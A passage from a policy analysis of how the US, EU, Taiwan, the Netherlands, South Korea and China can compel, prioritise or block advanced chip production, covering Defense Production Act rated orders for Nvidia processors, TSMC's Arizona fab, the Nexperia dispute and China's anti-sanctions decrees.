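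With two dies in each processor and a packaging yield of 98%, Nvidia needs about 102,000 good dies. At 38 good dies per wafer, making them takes nearly 2,700 wafers, or 18% of a month's output if the fab makes 15,000 wafers a month.

Who has to wait depends on what Nvidia has already ordered. A supplier must rearrange its schedule only if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. If Nvidia already has 2,700 suitable wafers in production, it can give the finished processors to the Pentagon without changing the fab's schedule, and a cloud company that expected those processors gets its order later.

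If Nvidia needs additional wafers, the fab has to make room for them, and Apple or another customer may have to wait. Fabs can mark urgent lots to go first at each machine, which speeds them up and slows everything else. Even an urgent advanced wafer takes months to make. If the Pentagon asked for delivery in three weeks, TSMC would have to reject the date and offer the earliest one it could meet. An earlier DO order for another defence contractor would stay ahead of the AI chips, and a DX order for submarine electronics would move ahead of them.

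The priority then has to survive the rest of the supply chain.

| Supplier | Does the rating bind it? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, California | Yes | Get the first processors Nvidia receives |
| TSMC's Arizona fab | Yes | Move its wafers ahead of other customers' |
| TSMC's packaging plants, Taiwan | No | Ask TSMC, Nvidia or Taiwan's government for help |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | No | Ask under a voluntary arrangement |
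| Micron, Idaho | Yes | Get the first memory stacks Micron can supply |

Nvidia would have to pass the priority rating on to any American supplier, but Congress can't make a packaging company in Taiwan put the Pentagon's order first. Nvidia could still use the capacity it has already booked there to package the Pentagon's dies first.

The 51,000 or so packages would also need about 408,000 stacks of memory. Micron could help because it is an American company. It could fill a rated order partly from its plants in Asia if the governments there allowed the exports. Nvidia would also need to have tested Micron's memory for that processor.

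The fab adds less to the government's reach than the table suggests. Even if TSMC made every B200 in Taiwan, the Pentagon could still place its rated order with Nvidia, and Nvidia would have to fill that order first from whatever TSMC delivered. Nvidia sells millions of processors a year and could supply 50,000 without anyone giving an order to a fab.

The Arizona fab would add more to government control if the government wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, or if a war cut off deliveries from Taiwan. Nvidia can give the government only its own share of TSMC's output. With a fab in Phoenix, the government could also take capacity that Apple had booked there. In a blockade, dies made there might be the only new advanced TSMC dies available in America, although they would be of little use without somewhere to package them.

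The Selective Service Act goes further by letting the president take possession of a plant and have the government run it if the manufacturer refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War without using this procedure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). Seizing a fab would be a poor way to get chips quickly, because a fab needs thousands of specialised engineers and a steady supply of parts from abroad.

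### Asking allies for priority

The Pentagon has signed Security of Supply Arrangements with South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other countries. Each government promises to help the other get priority for defence orders with its own companies. In most of these countries, companies take part by signing a voluntary code of conduct. The Pentagon has not announced an arrangement with Taiwan, where it needs one most for AI chips.

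If SK Hynix signed such a code, the Pentagon could ask it to supply memory for the B200s ahead of commercial customers. But the company could decline without breaking the law, and South Korea's government might put its own military's orders first. The arrangements also cover only defence orders, so they wouldn't help an American AI company that was short of memory.

The Pentagon can put a priority rating on an ally's order at an American fab, because the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence includes military aid to other countries. A South Korean radar maker might therefore get wafers from a Phoenix fab before Apple does.

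### How Washington has used the act on AI

The clearest use of the act on AI so far has been to collect information. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it to make companies report their training of very large models, their safety test results and their measures to protect the finished models from theft. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for a large cluster was 10^20 operations per second, or about 22,000 B200s at their 8-bit rate.

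Critics argued that Biden had stretched a defence production law to supervise civilian software. No court settled the point. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The duty to report clusters was probably the most useful part for compute governance. It let officials learn about concentrations of chips inside the United States, where export controls don't apply. It covered chips made in any country, so it didn't depend on having a domestic fab.

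A dispute in February 2026 raised the possibility of using Title I on an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the act to compel the company or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. The Pentagon chose the label, and Anthropic sued.

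The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the product is essential to national defence and the other that it is a danger. The threat to use the act also had a specific legal weakness. Anthropic was already selling to the Pentagon, so the dispute was about the terms of use, not whose orders came first. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were part of its usual terms of sale, which a buyer with a rated order has to accept. The Pentagon could have replied that the statute is broader than the regulations, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Because the Pentagon never issued the order, no court had to choose between these readings.

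### Could the act limit private AI computing?

A large enough government purchase leaves fewer chips for everyone else. But a president worried about dangerous AI models might want to limit private training even if the government needed no more chips.

The allocation power appears broad enough to cover AI computing power. AI processors are "materials", and the act's definition of "facilities" covers most types of building, including data centres. BIS could cap the number of new processors that go to training very large models. In theory, it could also set conditions on how an existing data centre divides its computing power between customers. It could do both whether TSMC made the chips in Phoenix or Hsinchu, because the buyers and data centres are in the United States.

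The main obstacle to capping sales to AI developers in general is the set of findings required. Such a cap would control the civilian market, so the president would have to find that the government's own need for processors couldn't otherwise be met without serious hardship in that market. A president who has enough chips for the military but thinks private companies have too many can't honestly claim such a shortage.

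The president might try to avoid the findings by restricting only one or two companies, with his lawyers arguing that this isn't "general distribution". They could add that preventing a dangerous model promotes homeland security. The text offers some support for this argument, since the allocation clause doesn't expressly limit the president to increasing supply. But the act's title and stated purposes are about production, and the Supreme Court has been wary of reading old emergency laws broadly. In February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let a president impose tariffs. A court would probably be at least as sceptical of a permanent limit on AI training based on a law for getting war supplies.

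A temporary limit during a real shortage would be much easier to defend. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped most deliveries, the president could truthfully call AI processors scarce and reserve new ones for defence, hospitals and power companies. Private training would slow, but only while the shortage lasted. Developers would keep the chips they already had, unless officials took the more drastic step of allocating space in data centres.

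Competing AI companies could also agree to limit their own training. If the president found a direct threat to national defence, the government could approve such a voluntary agreement and give the companies a defence against antitrust claims. This would avoid the argument over the allocation power, but a company that refused to sign could keep training.

### Priority orders in the European Union

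The European Union has a power similar to the rated order, but under stricter conditions. Under the EU Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can place priority-rated orders only after the Council, which represents the member states, has declared a semiconductor crisis. The shortage must be serious enough to stop critical sectors such as energy, transport, health or defence from getting or repairing essential products. In late 2025, when European carmakers ran short of basic chips from the Dutch company Nexperia, the Council didn't declare a crisis.

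The orders can go only to companies that have a special status under the act for new types of fab, or that accepted the possibility of priority orders in return for public money. The special status also brings benefits such as faster permits. A company can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or the order would cause it particular hardship. Unless it is excused, it must fill the order at a fair price and put it ahead of its existing contracts.

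The EU therefore gets its priority rights partly from companies that accept them in exchange for subsidies or status. The Defense Production Act applies to any capable company in the United States, even one that has never taken public money. The European approach gives companies more certainty, but it leaves out fabs whose owners never agreed to such an exchange.

The EU Chips Act also does little for AI chips at present. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden plans to use processes between 12 and 28 nanometres, which no designer would choose for a leading accelerator. Intel's more advanced fab in Ireland mainly makes Intel's own processors. If another country, such as the United States, imposes priority orders on a chip company in the EU, the act requires the company to tell the Commission, which may respond with its own priority orders if critical sectors would suffer.

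The Commission opened a consultation on revising the act in September 2025. Making a crisis easier to declare, or obliging every large fab to accept priority orders, would bring the European power closer to the American one. But no revision can give the Commission priority for AI dies that European fabs don't make. A revision could still be useful for the power electronics and other simpler chips that data centres need.

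### The GAIN AI Act

Some U.S. lawmakers have tried to put private American buyers first. Under Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, a company that wanted to export advanced AI chips to China or another country of concern would have had to certify that it had given American customers the first chance to buy them, had no backlog of American orders and wasn't offering the foreign buyer better terms.

Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of accelerators, supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company didn't deprive American customers to serve anyone else. The Senate included the measure in its version of the 2026 defence act, but Congress left it out of the final law.

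The table compares it with the two laws on priority orders.

| Law | Who goes first | When it applies | Does it depend on a domestic fab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Buyers with orders for approved defence programmes | At any time, while the act is in force | Yes, for priority over the fab's other customers |
| EU Chips Act | Critical sectors | During a declared chip crisis | Yes |
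| GAIN AI Act (not enacted) | American buyers in general | When a company seeks to export to a country of concern | No |

The GAIN AI Act relied on export licences, so it wouldn't have needed a domestic fab, but it would have been a weak way to distribute chips. A start-up in Texas would have gone ahead of a buyer in Shanghai, but not ahead of Microsoft, and it would still have had to pay Nvidia's price. The bill also gave no preference to the government.

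BIS later adopted part of the idea without Congress by including a condition on foundry capacity in its January 2026 policy on the H200. A later administration could drop that condition, which is one argument for putting it in a statute. By November 2026 Banks was promoting the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports. The Korea Times listed it among three chip measures in the Senate's new defence bill but did not list the GAIN AI Act.

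## Who commands a fab that belongs to a foreign company?

The Pentagon can have its wafers made first at TSMC's Phoenix fab because the TSMC subsidiary that runs it is an American company operating in the United States. But the subsidiary belongs to TSMC in Hsinchu, which developed the fab's manufacturing process and sent many of the engineers who run it. Taiwan's government has its own powers over that parent company.

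The host state, where a fab stands, generally controls the site and the local subsidiary, while the home state, where the fab's owner is based, controls the parent company, its engineers and its technology. At TSMC's fab in Phoenix, for example, American officials can search the building and stop goods from leaving it. Taiwanese officials can forbid TSMC to invest there and prosecute people who take the company's secrets out of Taiwan.

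A foreign-owned fab adds less to the host government's control than a domestically owned one, because the parent company's home government can order it to withhold something from the fab. No other government can do this to Intel's fabs in Arizona, because Intel is itself an American company.

### When two governments give opposite orders

In 1965 the US Treasury ordered Fruehauf, an American trailer maker, to make its French subsidiary cancel a contract to supply trailers to a French truck company, which planned to sell the finished vehicles to China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris. The judges feared that breaking the contract would ruin the subsidiary and put more than 600 people out of work, so they appointed an administrator to run it for three months and deliver the trailers. The Treasury dropped the matter because the American parent no longer controlled the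 subsidiary.

A Dutch court reached a similar result in 1982, after President Reagan banned supplies for a Soviet gas pipeline and applied the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor Nederland, a subsidiary of a Texas company, withheld ground sensors bound for the Soviet Union. The court in The Hague ruled that Sensor was a Dutch company and had to deliver them despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the ban two months later.

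Both courts followed the law of the country where the company had to act. The American Law Institute's influential 1987 restatement of foreign relations law sets out much the same principle. Under it, a state generally shouldn't make someone do something in another country that is illegal there, but it may make foreigners obey its law on its own territory, even if their home state objects. That favours the US government on what the fab does in Phoenix and Taiwan's government on what TSMC does in Hsinchu.

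American judges also apply comity, the practice of respecting other countries' laws and interests where they can. If a company says foreign law forbids it to hand over documents, the judge considers how important and specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and which country's interests would suffer more. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Aérospatiale* (1987), but it also held that a French law against disclosure didn't stop American courts from ordering it.

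A company can sometimes plead foreign compulsion, meaning that another government left it no choice. In 1970 the defence succeeded for oil companies that had refused to sell Venezuelan crude to an American refiner because Venezuela's government had forbidden it. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $147 million price-fixing judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. In both cases the conduct the foreign government ordered took place abroad, and the plaintiffs were private companies. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have a much weaker defence if Taiwan told it to ignore a search warrant in Phoenix.

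Some governments pass blocking laws, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign rules, to give them a stronger excuse for refusing. The European Union has had one since 1996, but it covers only listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and none on chip controls. Even for the listed laws, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that national judges must consider whether enforcing the ban would cost a company too much. The case concerned Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, which had cut off an Iranian bank's phone lines.

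### Taiwan's hold on the Arizona fab

Taiwan limits how new a process TSMC may use abroad. In April 2025 its legislature gave the government clearer grounds, including national security, for refusing large investments abroad. Officials said then that TSMC would have to keep its newest process in Taiwan. By December they were describing a stricter limit, called N-2, which allows a process to go abroad only when it is at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan.

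The 4-nanometre process in Phoenix meets Taiwan's two-generation limit because TSMC has since introduced 3- and 2-nanometre processes in Taiwan. The 3-nanometre fab planned for 2027 is harder to classify. Its process is one generation behind 2 nanometres, and two behind only if officials count A16, an improved 2-nanometre process with power wiring on the back of the chip, as a separate generation. The 2-nanometre fab will raise the same question about A14, which TSMC plans for 2028. Taiwan's government can therefore speed up or delay Phoenix by choosing how to count generations.

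Taiwan's government can also block TSMC from funding its Arizona fabs. TSMC needed the government's approval for its July 2026 payment to Arizona and will need it again for later fabs. These powers give the government far more influence over TSMC than its shareholding does.

Taiwan uses criminal law to protect its chip technology. Its list of core national technologies includes processes of 14 nanometres and below, and anyone who steals them for use abroad can face up to 12 years in prison. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers with taking 2-nanometre secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. Three months later, after TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, prosecutors searched his homes. Intel denied receiving any secrets. The American government may want Intel to catch up with TSMC, but Taiwan can prosecute anyone within its reach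 who breaks the law to help Intel.

Taiwan's export list covers only goods that leave Taiwan, so it would not cover a sale directly from Phoenix to a listed buyer such as SMIC. But TSMC has been packaging its Phoenix dies in Taiwan, and Taiwan's export law applies to them when they leave as finished processors.

The US government's powers at the site, such as warrants, subpoenas and rated orders, don't depend on who owns the fab. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, also reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, and the president can block them. The committee generally can't review a factory that a foreign company builds from scratch, as TSMC did in Arizona, but it could review a sale of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to another foreign company.

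The table sets out what each government could do if the two disagreed.

| Activity | Could Taiwan stop it? | Could the US stop it? | Could the US compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building another fab in Phoenix | Yes, by refusing the investment | Yes, for example through permits | No |
| Moving a newer process to Phoenix | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers | No |
| Running the existing fab | Only indirectly, by cutting off the parent's help | Yes | Partly, through rated orders |
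| Packaging Phoenix dies in Taiwan | Yes | Yes, by keeping the dies in the US | No |

Taiwan couldn't compel TSMC to keep its Phoenix fab running if the United States ordered it to close. Neither government could make the engineers do good work there. In 2024, about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. If those workers went home, the recipes would still be in the fab's computers, but the remaining staff would struggle to correct a falling yield or introduce a new process.

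American officials can use tariffs and subsidies to bargain for what they can't order. They have had some success, since TSMC keeps raising its planned investment. In early 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, but Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible.

### Nexperia

The Netherlands tested its powers as a host state on the chipmaker Nexperia in September 2025. Nexperia, a former part of Philips based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). A Dutch law for screening such purchases took effect in 2023 and doesn't apply to deals that old.

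The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* (Jacobs) reports that American officials then warned the Dutch that restrictions would probably grow unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list to subsidiaries, which brought Nexperia under the same restrictions.

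The next day, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, which nobody had invoked since 1952, to issue an order that let him block company decisions. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government said the reason was Zhang's improper transfer of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

Some of Nexperia's board members had separately gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. The court suspended Zhang after finding "valid reasons to doubt sound management", according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025). It also put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The alleged conflicts of interest included a $200 million wafer order from another company linked to Zhang, according to Particle.news' *China Restricts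 Some Nexperia Exports as Dutch Oversight of Chipmaker Deepens*.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports of certain Nexperia products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but it sent roughly 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging, mostly to its own plant in Dongguan. The Dutch controlled the head office but couldn't get the finished chips. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to halt production of some cars.

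Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called China's steps a show of goodwill. Jacobs's headline about handing the company back is misleading, because the court's measures didn't depend on the order. Nexperia confirmed at the time that Zhang was still suspended and Wingtech still couldn't vote its shares.

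By then the company had split. The head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and accused the Chinese unit of ignoring its instructions. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* acknowledges that the rift severely disrupted production and that it opened after the court first intervened.

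Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over Nexperia. In August the court there froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze wouldn't affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

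On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims before a court in Dongguan within seven days. In one, Wingtech had asked for all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company, free of charge, unless the Dutch investigation stopped. Breaching most of the order's terms carries fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

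The Dutch ruling still has some force, because Wingtech's most valuable asset in the Netherlands is Nexperia itself. But it can't force the plant in Dongguan to package wafers. The officials the court put in charge say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. The officials are asking investors about buying a stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny that they currently want to divide the business.

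The intervention achieved part of its purpose. The Dutch government wanted to keep technology and production in Europe, and the European fabs still belong to a company run from Nijmegen. It also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan. Part of that drop is probably accounting, since a parent doesn't count the sales of a company it no longer controls. But the order was also meant to keep Nexperia's chips available in an emergency, and it helped to cause a supply emergency.

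### Korean fabs in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Although these fabs are in China and their owners are South Korean, the US government has made the most important decisions about them since 2022.

The plants need American machines and spare parts. When BIS restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two Korean companies a year's exemption. A year later it made them "validated end-users", which let them import the approved equipment without separate licences or a time limit.

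BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw this status from 31 December. It would license what the fabs needed to keep running, but not new capacity or better technology, and it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year. South Korea's government negotiated for the companies. Shortly before the deadline, BIS approved their equipment for the whole of 2026 at once, so the fabs never stopped. TSMC got a similar annual approval for its fab in Nanjing.

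An annual approval keeps production going but gives the companies much less security, because they must apply again for 2027. No owner will put billions of dollars into a new line if BIS might refuse the machines for it. China can't solve this by ordering Samsung to modernise Xi'an, and South Korea can do so only by persuading Washington.

The direct effect on AI chips is small, because the memory dies for AI processors come mostly from fabs in South Korea. But the case shows that the rule of thumb is incomplete, since a third state that supplies essential machines can have more influence over a fab's future than the host state or the owner's home state. Phoenix also depends on a third state, because its EUV machines come from the Netherlands. This dependence goes largely unnoticed for now because a general EU authorisation lets ASML ship most controlled goods to the United States without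 individual licences.

### China's laws against foreign rules

Samsung's subsidiary in Xi'an may break Chinese law if it refuses to supply a Chinese customer because BIS forbids the sale. Since 2020, Beijing has developed several ways to punish such refusals, as Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) explains.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
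|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Unreliable Entity List | Trade and investment bans on named foreign companies |
| January 2021 | Blocking Rules | Orders not to obey a foreign law; injured parties can sue |
| June 2021 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Asset freezes and visa bans; injured parties can sue |
| March 2025 | Rules for applying the 2021 law | Seizure of intellectual property, bans on leaving China |
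| 7 April 2026 | Decree 834, on supply chains | Investigation of foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones |
| 13 April 2026 | Decree 835, on foreign jurisdiction | Malicious Entity List, prohibition orders |

Under Decree 834, officials can investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal dealings with a Chinese one or threatens to damage China's supply chains. They can then restrict its trade and its staff's right to live in China. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) suggests this could cover companies that refuse sales to comply with foreign export controls. The decree also forbids unlawful collection of information about supply chains but doesn't define what that means, so an auditor who visits a customer in China to check where its AI chips are might be at risk.

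Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper and may announce its decision. After that, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so, though Chinese companies, including the local subsidiaries of foreign ones, can ask for an exemption. Officials can summon a company that disobeys and then issue a prohibition order. A company that defies the order can lose its right to trade, bid for public contracts or send data abroad, as Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) explains. Foreigners who promote such measures can be put on the Malicious Entity List and can also lose their assets in China as a result.

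Two Chinese lawyers from the firm Global Law Office describe a narrower risk in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026). They point out that officials may choose not to announce a measure or issue an order, and that administrative penalties follow only when a company defies an order addressed to it. They expect the Malicious Entity List to name mainly politicians, think tanks and scholars. But they agree that once officials have announced a measure, Chinese companies can sue those who carry it out.

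It is hard to predict how often Beijing will use these powers. Debevoise considers past use relatively rare, while Morgan Lewis counts 67 additions to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from three in 2024. Many were American defence companies, which had little business in China to lose. Another addition was TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor. In October 2025 China also sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for helping a US trade investigation. It suspended those sanctions a month later as part of its truce with Washington.

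In May 2026 China ordered its citizens and companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of trading in Iranian oil. The order relied mainly on older laws, including the 2021 Blocking Rules. A similar order against BIS's chip rules would be a much bigger step. It would require Samsung's and TSMC's Chinese subsidiaries to supply customers that BIS bars them from supplying. BIS could respond by refusing the subsidiaries' next equipment licences, and China would then lose chip production.

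Private lawsuits may matter sooner. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses Nexperia of carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch. The phrase comes from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese chip designer that lost its orders after BIS's rule of November 2026 could try the same argument against a foundry with a fab in China.

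### What America's allies can order

Allied governments have some of these powers too, though usually narrower ones than Washington's. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) divides export powers into four kinds: controls on listed goods, on named buyers, on particular uses, and on services such as repairing a machine.

A government may be able to stop only some of a foreign company's employees from providing services. When BIS restricted the work of US persons in China in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. Its Dutch engineers could continue because Dutch law had no such rule, so the United States needed the Dutch government to stop them.

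| Government | Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Power over owners or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for advanced lithography machines since 2023; more inspection equipment since April 2025 | Investment screening; Goods Availability Act |
| European Union | Common list, extended in November 2025 to more chip technology | Mostly left to member states |
| Japan | Licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023; wider controls on military uses since October 2025 | Investment screening; planned golden share in Rapidus |
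| South Korea | Licences for listed strategic goods; higher fines since July 2025 | Approval or notice before core technologies leave |
| Taiwan | Permits for listed goods and buyers; Huawei and SMIC listed in June 2025 | N-2 limit and investment approval |

South Korea, like Taiwan, also has a say in what technology its chipmakers take abroad. Samsung's advanced processes are core national technologies, so this power covers what Samsung takes to its fab in Texas. If the Korean government funded the research behind a process, Samsung needs the government's approval to transfer it.

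None of these governments has a rule as broad as the FDPR, whose legality critics already dispute. The EU has a further difficulty because its member states still enforce their own export controls, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes. When Nexperia's customers in Germany ran short of chips, the decisive government orders came from the Netherlands and China.

Washington still needs these countries because memory makers in South Korea and toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands can supply much of what a Chinese competitor lacks. The MIT Center for International Studies considers their cooperation essential to slowing China's progress. The FDPR covers many of their products, but using it against an ally's largest companies has serious drawbacks, so the United States has mostly preferred to negotiate. It left Japanese and Dutch toolmakers out of parts of its December 2024 rules because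 their governments had their own controls.

### Does mutual dependence make governments careful?

The Nexperia case suggests that a government can take control of a company and still lose its products if a later step in production takes place in the owner's home country. The Dutch had control of the owner's votes, and the head office and courts were in the Netherlands, but China could block exports from the packaging plant on its territory.

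TSMC's Arizona production is split the same way, with wafers made in the host country and packaged in TSMC's home country. If the US government took over the fab and Taiwan objected, Taiwan could withhold the finished processors by blocking a few flights of dies.

An earlier seizure worked better for the host government. In 1942 the US government took over General Aniline & Film, a maker of dyes and photographic film that it believed was under German control, and kept the company until 1965. The company could keep producing because its factories and chemists were in the United States.

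A more hopeful reading of Nexperia is that governments that depend on each other's factories make more threats than they carry out. Both governments in the dispute backed down within about seven weeks, because carmakers on several continents needed the chips and China wanted to keep exporting. The Korean fabs also kept their machines. BIS could have closed the fabs, but that would have hurt an ally and raised memory prices for American buyers.

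The record supports this for governments, but much less for companies and courts. The political leaders' caution ended the emergency without repairing the supply chain. Karremans could suspend his order, but he had no power to withdraw the court case, reunite Nexperia's two halves or restore the trust of customers who had found other suppliers. A year after both governments stepped back, the head office and the Dongguan plant were still suing each other.

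Dependence also shrinks when governments and companies respond to it. Nexperia is moving its packaging to other countries, and the Chinese side has found its own suppliers, according to Nexperia's lawsuit. Each side will have less reason for restraint in another dispute. Some people in Taiwan believe that America is more likely to defend the island because it needs Taiwanese chips, and they fear that the Arizona fabs will reduce America's dependence on them. The N-2 limit preserves part of that need.

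Taiwan is far less likely than China to retaliate against Washington, since it relies on American weapons and diplomatic support. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan is a greater danger to the Phoenix fab than retaliation. Taiwan's government might then be willing but unable to help, and engineers in Hsinchu might no longer be able to advise the fab. American officials would face little legal resistance in Phoenix, but they would have to keep the fab running without that help.
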